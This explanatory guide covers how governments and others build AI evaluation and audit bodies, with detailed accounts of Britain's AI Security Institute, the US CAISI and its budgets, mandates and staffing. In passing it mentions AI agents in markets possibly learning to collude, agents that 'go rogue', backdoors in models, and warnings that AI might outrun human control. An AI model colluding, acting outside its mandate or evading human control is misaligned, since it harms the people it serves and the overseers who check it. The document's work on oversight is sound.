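# How to build institutions that evaluate and audit AI

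## What AI evaluation and audit bodies are

AI evaluation and audit bodies are organisations that test artificial intelligence systems, or examine the companies that make them, from outside those companies. Some are part of government, and others are private firms or charities. Much of their work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are the software behind chatbots and, increasingly, "agents" that carry out tasks without a person prompting each step. Britain opened the first such government institute in November 2023. Three years later, nine countries and the European Union belonged to a network of these institutes, and several US states had passed laws on private AI auditors.

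### Why anyone outside the developer would test

A developer knows how it trained its model, which tests the model failed, and which tests nobody ran, and it earns money by selling the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard argument from the economics of safety regulation that whoever runs a risky activity knows more about the risk than anyone else, but may still spend too little on understanding or reducing it.

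*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a sincere developer can misjudge its own product, because close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts and lack expertise in some of the fields where harm might occur. Incentives make this worse, since a safety team facing a launch date comes under pressure to narrow its tests or sign off early. A careless company can also make the same claims as a careful one without paying for safety work, and if customers can't tell the two apart, the careful company isn't rewarded for what it spent.

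Brundage and colleagues think that AI developers should publish more, but that this won't be enough. Some details have to stay confidential (a full account of how a safeguard works would also help people break it), and many of the rest mean little to a non-specialist. So somebody has to see the private material and report a conclusion that others can rely on. Company staff have access to that material but lack credibility, while outsiders are usually credible but lack access. Most of the design problems in this field come from trying to combine access and credibility in one organisation.

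There is real evidence that outside testing works when developers cooperate. Brundage and colleagues cite tests before release by the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. Those developers had agreed to the tests and accepted the results, so we can learn little from these cases about what happens when a developer disputes a finding or would rather not hear it. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have some stake in the case for auditing.

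### Evaluation, verification, audit, accreditation

People use these words loosely, so an invented example helps to keep them apart. A company called Northgate releases a model called Heron. Northgate claims on the launch page that Heron refuses 98 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. It also promises in its safety policy not to sell any model until a safety committee has seen the results of biology and hacking tests.

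An *evaluation* is a test or study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. An outside laboratory sends Heron 500 dangerous requests, reworded using real attackers' methods, and Heron answers 60. The result, 12 per cent, is a measurement but not yet a verdict, because nobody has decided how many answers would be too many.

*Verification* means checking whether a specific claim is true. A verifier obtains Northgate's own test questions, reruns them on the version that went on sale, and gets 98 per cent, which confirms the claim. The laboratory's 12 per cent is also correct, because only Northgate's questions used plain wording.

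An *audit* is an independent examination of whether a company or system meets stated requirements, ending in a reasoned finding. The auditor takes Northgate's policy as the requirement, reads the committee's minutes, interviews staff and compares dates. The committee approved Heron on a Tuesday, before the hacking tests finished that Friday, so the auditor reports that Northgate broke its own policy and explains how. If the committee had waited for the tests to finish before approving Heron, Northgate would have passed, even though Heron still answers 60 dangerous requests in 500. An audit can be no more demanding than the requirements it uses, so Brundage and colleagues want meaningful safety standards as well as auditors.

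In *accreditation*, an authority assesses the auditor, not Heron. It checks that the auditor has the skill, independence and procedures for the work, and can withdraw its recognition later. Accreditation is mostly missing for AI. Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

### Five kinds of body

The best-known kind is the state testing institute. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research directorate in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. A state institute has the advantage of having no financial stake in the result, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). It can also run some tests that private testers can't. *AI Safety Institutes*,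 an overview on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that only authorised government bodies may run certain tests that touch on national security.

AISI lacks the power to compel developers, which a regulator with inspection powers has. One such regulator is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can request information from developers and impose sanctions. In 2024, the think tank CFG compared the early institutes in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* and found that only the AI Office had regulatory powers. CFG also cautioned that an office that may later punish a company could find it harder to win that company's trust.

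A private body that a public authority recognises as qualified to check AI systems against set criteria is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO). IVOs are so new that the real example is still a scheme for recognising them rather than a firm. California passed a law in September 2026, SB 813, under which a state agency will designate IVOs that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Finance already has a working version, in which accounting firms register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US non-profit that inspects their audits. Accenture is a private firm doing similar work, and according to Kalkar and colleagues it is building an evaluation practice in partnership with Anthropic. But Anthropic chose Accenture itself, whereas an IVO must be recognised by a public authority.

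METR is a non-profit research organisation in California that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Three of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Non-profit evaluators can move quickly and build rare expertise, but they have no public mandate. Outside evaluators usually get access when a developer invites them, and the developer can limit what they see or stop using them.

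Lastly, public audit offices examine the government's own systems. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General tried to audit an algorithmic system at the state's unemployment agency. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the agency depended on an outside contractor for its data and failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which delayed the audits. The auditors had the right to request this information, but the agency did not control it.

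Whether a country needs all five is open to argument. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. Part of the answer is that a hired firm works on the questions in its contract, and a government may have others, some of them classified. A little survey evidence also supports combining mechanisms. Respondents in a 2026 study that Kalkar and colleagues cite rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms, though these ratings are opinions rather than counts of harms caught.

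### From question to decision

The work of any of these bodies runs from a question, through access and a test, to a finding and then a decision.

An evaluation or audit body needs a mandate, which makes it responsible for asking particular questions. A body with a mandate for catastrophic risks will ask whether Heron could help an amateur make a pathogen, but not whether a hiring tool built on Heron treats applicants fairly. Kalkar and colleagues criticize most US proposals for leaning towards catastrophic risks.

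Next comes access, by agreement or by law. It can mean the model itself, test records, or interviews with staff. Ordinary customer access is often too little, because a refusal hides what the model could have answered. Developers therefore often lend the American government institute versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the institute.)

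A test needs staff who can run it and methods that measure the right thing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct will pass an agent that made a serious mistake while booking it, and there is no standard process yet for checking the steps the agent took.

Evaluators need a separate method for drawing findings from results. Kalkar and colleagues propose tying each finding to a particular version and use of the system, and letting the evaluator conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Without that option, a company could escape a bad result by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system.

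Then somebody has to act on the finding, which takes the authority to delay a release, demand a repair, impose a fine or refuse to buy. The testing body does not need this authority itself, but its finding has to reach someone who has it.

These steps depend on one another, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. As an invented example, if each of the five steps held 90% of the time, independently of the rest, all five would hold together about 59% of the time. If access held only 20% of the time, that figure would drop to 13%. Perfecting the other four steps would then raise it only to 20%, whereas raising access to 50% and leaving the others unchanged would raise it to 33%. Real steps are not independent, but even so, all five can't hold together more often than the least reliable one does.

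Evaluation bodies fail at different stages. In Michigan, the problem was access. The EU AI Office had legal authority from the start, but CFG found that it still had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist more than 100 days after its launch. The American institute is the most instructive case because its access was so good. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that the public had never seen. By November, the Associated Press reported, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. It may still be passing results privately to developers and other agencies, but those results don't reach a hospital or a voter trying to judge a model.

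### From Bletchley to late 2026

- April 2023: the British government starts a Foundation Model Taskforce, as Infosecurity Magazine recounts; it later becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 2 November 2023: at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute, which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presents as the world's first. Its stated mission, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The United States announces its own institute at the same summit.
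- Early 2024: Japan, Singapore and the EU AI Office follow, by CSIS's account.
- 21 November 2024: institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco, six months after a statement of intent in Seoul.
- 14 February 2025: Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renames the British institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Parliament Kyle (2025) explains that the new name better reflects its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.
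- June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that NIST (2025) lists among that month's announcements.
- December 2025: the network drops "safety" as well and becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain takes over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.
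- September 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. California passes its law on IVOs.
- 24 October 2026: the British government announces a further £120 million for AISI, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.
- By early November 2026: CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match, almost word for word, those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which set up CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI".

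## Choosing the mandate and the place in government

Before hiring anyone, the founders of an evaluation body have to decide which harms it will look for, whether it will advise or regulate, which department will house it, and whether it will rest on a statute or on a minister's decision. Britain and the United States made almost the same choices in 2023. Each set up a technical institute inside a civilian department to test models by agreement, with no statute and no powers over developers. Three years later, Britain's AISI briefs the prime minister, while its American counterpart has little influence on decisions about new models. The formal choices matter, but they clearly aren't the only things that determine an institute's influence.

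### Which harms to cover

The phrase "AI safety" is too vague to serve as a mandate. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) finds at least four meanings in use: research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended, tests for dangerous capabilities, engineering to make products reliable, and the design of institutions to govern the most advanced AI. If a founder writes only "safety" into the mandate, critics can fault the institution for neglecting any of the four.

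The British government was more specific when it renamed its institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* includes fraud and child sexual abuse in the remit alongside weapons and cyber-attacks, but leaves out bias and freedom of speech. This is wider than "catastrophic risks only" because it covers serious crimes that are hardly catastrophes, such as a gang faking a bank official's face on a video call. The government mainly excluded harms whose definition the political parties dispute.

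Kyle's reason, given in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was that the institute's staff are scientists, and it isn't their job to decide what counts as bias or discrimination. This is probably the best argument for a narrow scope. Chemists can largely agree on whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, but whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly depends partly on how fairness is defined, and a civil servant who chooses the definition is making a political choice.

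A narrow scope may also help a body outlast a change of government. Reich (2025) made this case for the American institute in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, reasoning that the Trump administration had as much reason as its predecessor to worry about biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks. Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, had worked at the institute until three days before Donald Trump's inauguration.

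But everyday harms are already happening, often to people who can't discover the cause. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool, for example, never sees the tool's error rate. Kalkar and colleagues complain that US proposals lean towards catastrophic risks. Their complaint has force because a harm left out of one body's mandate isn't automatically covered by another's. Britain relies on its existing regulators for harms outside the mandate. In March 2026 a voluntary forum of four of them warned that AI agents trading in markets might learn to collude, but GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*, an opinion piece from August, complained that no regulatory framework was in sight.

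The public can also misunderstand a narrow mandate. Reich worried that people would mistake the American institute for a safety certification agency, although it tested only for a few specific dangers and its results did not apply to ordinary uses. If a government institute found that Heron, the invented model from the previous section, gave no useful help with pathogens, Northgate's customers might hear only that the government had tested Heron and found it safe.

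One option is for a central body to develop tests that other regulators apply. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican leading the effort in the House of Representatives to establish CAISI in statute, described its evaluations as part of a "regulatory toolbox" for industry regulators, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The central body would employ the scarce specialists and test for severe dangers itself, while banking or employment regulators would use its methods on products in their fields. This looks better than asking one small team to cover everything, provided someone checks whether the other regulators have the staff to use the tools.

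### Advising or regulating

A body that only advises can win cooperation without waiting for a law. Reich thinks voluntary testing suited the developers from the start, because it let them claim credibly that they weren't just evaluating themselves and might limit their liability after a disaster. An advisory body can also supply evidence to politicians who disagree about policy. When AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

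The drawback is that anyone can ignore an adviser. Nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026. Companies can also stop cooperating. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Reuters in August that he would consider a law requiring testing before deployment if one became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

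Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an intermediate approach in their draft Great American AI Act of June 2026. Transformer describes a version in which CAISI would license and oversee IVOs. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could disregard its recommendations. CAISI would thus gain authority over the auditors but remain an adviser to developers.

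### Which department

A department brings its main purpose and habits about secrecy to an evaluation body it houses. CAISI could share findings with the public and other researchers because it sits within NIST, a civilian scientific agency in the Commerce Department. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this openness was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control (the report also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

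But Commerce exists to promote economic growth, and a bad test result may delay a profitable product. Some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War, according to Transformer. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Policymakers also disagree about what CAISI should do within Commerce. At the January hearing where Obernolte spoke of a toolbox, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wanted it to focus on technical standards because NIST is good at those.

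Wallsten proposes a research institution outside government, well away from any capital city, with an endowment that its donors can't take back. He argues that government bodies are politically fragile and that universities aren't reliably safer, since Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. His concerns apply to AI testing bodies better than his proposal does, because his institution would study incentives and institutions and wouldn't need access to companies' models. A testing body needs that access and, for some threats, classified information too.

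### A minister's decision or a statute

A minister can act quickly. Kamala Harris, then vice president, announced the American institute in November 2023, and by April 2024 it had a director and its first senior technical staff. Congress had neither authorised nor funded it, so, as Reich recalls, it ran on leftover money in the Commerce budget, and Stanford lent him to the government free of charge. Legislation was slower. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all endorsed an earlier bill to create such a centre, and the House Science Committee approved it in September 2024. That approval is the last action recorded in the committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

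Ministerial decisions are also easy to correct. In a single day, Kyle renamed AISI, redefined its scope and announced a new team on criminal misuse, and his successors could reverse all of that just as fast. A statute makes such reversals harder. It may also help with recruitment, since good researchers are less likely to leave a secure job for an office that might close after the next election. Obernolte argued in January that it is unhealthy for every new administration to set up a new agency for the same work.

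### CAISI in 2026

Events at CAISI later that year show how much an administration can change when no statute prevents it. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, and four days later the White House removed him. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, and some officials gave the Wall Street Journal the same explanation. In May White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

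In early June Trump signed an executive order on government access to new AI models. Within about a week, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. Hindustan Times describes a struggle over who would control testing. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted security to count for more, while other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the industry.

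The security officials had reason to worry, because Anthropic's new model, Mythos, could carry out cyberattacks, and criminals might learn where to start from a detailed public assessment of such a model. That risk would justify withholding the dangerous details, as researchers who find software flaws often do. But it is a weaker reason for suspending every public assessment, including those that compare models' general performance.

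CAISI also had little part in the year's biggest decisions on model releases. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, officials briefed Chris Fall, who led CAISI at the time, on the Anthropic model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic, but the pressure to reopen access came from Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Influence is hard to measure from outside, since a test result can shape a decision without anyone mentioning it. But CAISI had findings to report, and the people who made the decisions apparently did so on other grounds.

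The director who followed Burns resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. In early November the Associated Press reported that the White House had increased its control over the centre, now renamed CAISSI (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Two anonymous former officials said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

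Critics fear that politicians will now alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. The events of the spring give this view some support, because CAISI's trouble was partly that it was too far from the people making decisions. But the arrangement is informal and publication has halted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is advising the White House or taking instructions from it. If the findings went to both the White House and the public, outsiders could compare what each received.

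Reich hoped that a focus on national security would protect the institute, and was half right. The testing survived the change of president, so Wallsten's claim that the government "dismantled" the institute goes too far. But once models became dangerous enough to count as a security problem, security officials had good reason to claim the work. In June the White House issued a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI.

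### Why AISI has more influence

AISI has no more formal protection than CAISI and no more power over developers, but developers and ministers seem to take more notice of it. In the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI, though CAISI may have reported others privately. AISI was also the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

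Part of the explanation is that AISI has several times CAISI's money and staff. Its leaders are also well connected in government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. The security services have been more partners than rivals, and AISI works regularly with the National Cyber Security Centre. British politicians have also not interfered with the institute. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created it, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it.

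AISI is at least as close to the head of government as CAISSI has become. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might outrun human control, relying on advice in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). AISI's two directors had warned him that today's safety techniques have serious limits and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). AISI published the letter the same day at Burnham's request. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and assigned AISI to set out international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

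This comparison supports the view that closeness to government helps, at least where the body can still publish, but it isn't good evidence that AISI is independent. The letter suited Burnham, who wanted a G20 agreement on AI, and a prime minister who can ask for findings to be published can presumably also ask for them to be withheld. AISI has also had an easier task. Washington had to decide whether American companies could sell their most valuable products, and cabinet members and business leaders disagreed. Britain faced no such decision over Mythos, so ministers could easily welcome AISI's findings. We don't know how AISI would fare if its results threatened a large British investment.

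### The argument over AISI's form

By the autumn of 2026 AISI's position looked less secure. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). The government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Later that month the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that it can no longer take that access for granted. In October Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

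One answer is to turn AISI into a regulator. A Labour supporter argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the institute already has the technical expertise a regulator would need. The party's manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but more than a year after the election the government had not introduced a bill. Narayan thinks ministers should legislate only if the present arrangement stops protecting the public. That leaves open how they would notice in time, because a company that withholds a model also withholds the evidence that it is dangerous.

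Cavanaugh and Camilleri would widen AISI's role without giving it powers of compulsion. They want it to support Britain's private testing firms, partly by maintaining Inspect, its free evaluation software, and helping to define what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies other kinds of inspectors, could then approve the firms. AISI would also do more research on emerging problems, such as tracing what AI agents have done and on whose behalf. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that extending the mandate would take a political decision, and they warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff.

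These proposals would make AISI useful even when it had no new model to test. But they wouldn't secure access to the next model, and AISI's advice is worth having because of that access. If Britain does legislate, it might do better to give the new powers to a separate regulator and let AISI supply it with evidence. Developers could then keep treating AISI's staff as fellow researchers, though only up to a point, because they would know the regulator might see the findings.

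### What H.R. 9363 would fix in law

Obernolte's bill on CAISI, H.R. 9363, takes almost the opposite approach to that last problem. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The centre would evaluate American and foreign models, make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and help write voluntary standards, but it would have no regulatory or enforcement powers. No federal, state or local government could use information that a developer gave the centre to regulate that developer's related activities, and the centre couldn't publish the information without the developer's consent. Companies would have less reason to hide things from the testers, but a regulator might be unable to act on a danger that another part of government already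 knew about.

The bill would have changed some of the events of 2026 and left others as they were.

| What happened to CAISI in 2026 | What H.R. 9363 would change |
|---|---|
| The White House removed the director after four days. | Very little. The bill sets no fixed term and no limit on removal. |
| Officials halted the public assessments. | The director could publish evaluations but would have no duty to do so. A director who can lose the job at any time may not resist an order to stop. |
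| Others decided on model releases. | The director would get a seat in any White House interagency process on AI policy and could write directly to the National Security Council. Private conversations with the president would remain out of reach. |
| The post of director stayed vacant. | The Commerce Secretary would have three months to appoint the first director, with no deadline for replacing one who leaves. |
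| The White House asked for informal reports. | A formal channel would exist, along with a yearly report to Congress on the centre's goals and budget. |

The gap over removal would be hard to close. On 29 June 2026, four days after the committee approved the bill, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The ruling ended a ninety-year-old arrangement under which Congress could shield officials at expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). A court might treat a limit on removing CAISI's director differently, because the post is more junior and the Commerce Secretary would fill it under the bill, but nobody drafting a law can rely on that now.

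The democratic case for the ruling is that if a president can dismiss officials, voters know whom to blame for what those officials do. Caputo accepts that expert government had become too hard for outsiders to follow, but he thinks the Court is restoring accountability by reducing competence, just when advanced AI makes it more necessary. The case for presidential control is also weaker for test results than for policy, because elected politicians should decide whether Northgate may sell Heron but have no similar claim to decide whether it answered 60 dangerous requests or six.

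A duty to publish might therefore protect the centre better than job security for its director. Congress could require a summary of every evaluation within a set time, with an exception for dangerous details and a private report to the relevant committees whenever the centre used that exception. Officials could still withhold a summary or report, but they would be breaking the law, and Congress would know to ask why it was missing. No statute can make a president listen or make developers sign voluntary agreements. This statute would only authorise spending, which Congress would have to approve separately, and it would expire after five years.

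The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by 17 September the bill had still not reached the House floor and that Obernolte was hoping to combine it with related bills for a December vote. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote on 1 December that it was unclear what form the new majority's work on AI would take, or even whether a special committee would handle it. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

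## Working out budget and staff

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. Its sponsor, Obernolte, said at a House hearing in July 2026 that the centre would need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had proposed that sum in a committee amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer instead cites House rules, which stop a bill from allocating more to an agency than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million. The bill's figure therefore reflects a spending limit more than an estimate of the work. Founders who want a better figure can start by counting the evaluations they expect to run.

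### From workload to headcount

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Eight frontier developers each make four major releases a year, and the body tests all 32. Each evaluation takes five teams of three people four weeks, or 60 person-weeks, so a year's testing takes 1,920 person-weeks. One person has about 40 working weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, so the testing needs 48 people.

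Somebody also has to write the tests, and rewrite them as models improve. If everyone spends half their time developing methods, the body needs twice as many people:

(32 × 60) ÷ (40 × 0.5) = 96 people

At $400,000 a head for salary, benefits and overheads, they cost $38.4 million a year before computing.

The number of staff needed rises in proportion to the number of releases, which the developers decide. If each developer made six major releases a year, the body would need 144 people. It could manage with 60 people by giving half of the 32 releases a full evaluation and the other half a one-week check by the same 15 people. But somebody would have to judge in advance which updates were minor, and the developer knows more about that than the body does.

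An average also doesn't show how many staff the body needs in busy months. Forty-eight people can run three evaluations at once, but if five developers release models in the same month, the body needs 75 people. A body with 96 staff can manage by moving people off methods work, but this will delay new tests. It may not be able to wait for a quieter month, since Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have given outside evaluators very little time.

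AISI's figures provide a rough check on the example. DSIT (2026), the department that houses AISI, reported in July that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI was almost two and a half years old at the end of the period the report covers, so it had tested perhaps a dozen models a year. At 60 person-weeks each, a dozen evaluations would keep only 18 people busy. AISI was smaller at first and may test more deeply than the example allows, but the gap is more likely because most of its technical staff spend most of their time on research. Half may therefore be too small a share for methods.

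### From headcount to budget

The $38.4 million pays only for the people who design and run tests. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, included other expenses when it estimated CAISI's costs in 2026. It took a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads, which gives about $350,000 per person. It then added one support post for every six to ten technical ones, and 10% for other overheads. To that total it added 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. Applying the same ratios to the 96 people in the example, at $400,000 each, gives a budget of between $55 million and $58 million.

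The Institute for Progress arrived at $84 million because CAISI has more to do than test models. Its estimate includes $10.2 million for sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry. It also allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, but only $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations. The think tank expects staff to move from development to monitoring and running evaluations, since a finished test can be used for years before it needs a major update. That lifespan seems optimistic for at least some tests. In the same estimate, the think tank treats detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) as an open research problem that many more people could usefully work on.

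Another method is to divide an existing institute's whole budget by its number of technical staff. AISI had £66 million for 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025), or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is roughly $880,000 per technical employee. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff and $67 million to $155 million a year, or a similar $840,000 to a little over $1 million each. At AISI's rate, an institute with 96 technical staff would need about $85 million a year. A founder could use the $55 million figure for a body that only tests, and the $85 million figure for one that also does research and writes standards.

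The table converts the main American budgets and proposals into numbers of technical staff, at AISI's cost of $880,000 per person. The results are rough equivalents, not actual headcounts.

| Budget or proposal for CAISI | Amount a year | Technical staff at AISI's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2026 (FedScoop) | $10 million | 11 |
| Appropriation plus half of a two-year federal loan (Institute for Progress) | $15 million | 17 |
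| H.R. 9363 (FedScoop) | $20 million | 23 |
| "Limited" version (Institute for Progress) | $26 million | 30 |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 (Institute for Progress) | $27 million | 31 |
| Full version (Institute for Progress) | $84 million | 95 |
| Obernolte's estimate (FedScoop) | $100 million | 114 |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million, CAISI could do a little more of what it already does. With $26 million, it could run its core tests on new models but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The White House wrote its $27 million request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, the models that made AI hacking an urgent problem in Washington.

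The Federation of American Scientists proposes spending another $155 million to $275 million on setting up the centre, which would have its own computing facility. The facility could be quite small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. But it would need to be secure, because some tests require a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which foreign governments would like to steal. A new body can postpone part of this cost by running less sensitive tests on another department's computers.

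A regulator such as the EU AI Office has to calculate separately how many lawyers, inspectors and case officers it needs, because their workload depends more on investigations and disputes than on how often companies release models.

### Comparing the British and American budgets

Press reports disagree about how much more Britain spends. Transformer wrote in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, while an Associated Press report on ABC News in November put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Neither included its calculation, but the official figures can account for both. AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 is 5.9 times $15 million, which is CAISI's budget with the loan included. AISI's planned £60 million for 2026/27, about $80 million, is eight times CAISI's $10 million appropriation alone. For the current year, £60 million against $15 million gives a ratio of a little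 over five. The loan should count toward what CAISI can spend now, but not toward what it can rely on, because that money runs out.

Britain planned to keep AISI's budget at £60 million a year until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations" in DSIT's words. If costs rose by 3% a year, £60 million in the last year would buy only what £55 million buys in the first. The government added £120 million in October 2026, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for it. Spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the addition would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year.

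AISI may have trouble spending the new money well, because several newly funded bodies will want to hire from the same small group of specialists. The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre to look for software vulnerabilities. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

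### How AISI found its first researchers

AISI began with £100 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is more than a year and a half of its planned budget. The money came before the institute had produced anything, so the institute could promise recruits computers and colleagues from the start. The government also paid technical staff more than normal civil service scales allow and took researchers on secondment. DSIT has since set up a team to recruit AI specialists into government.

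Well-known researchers attract others, because people care about who they work with as well as what they earn. CAISI, for example, has little money, but its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer reports that many consider CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. But AISI has more than three times as many staff, so reputation apparently helps more with the quality of staff than with the number. Britain used all these methods together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, and a founder who copies only the salaries may not get the same results.

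### Permanent staff or tours of duty

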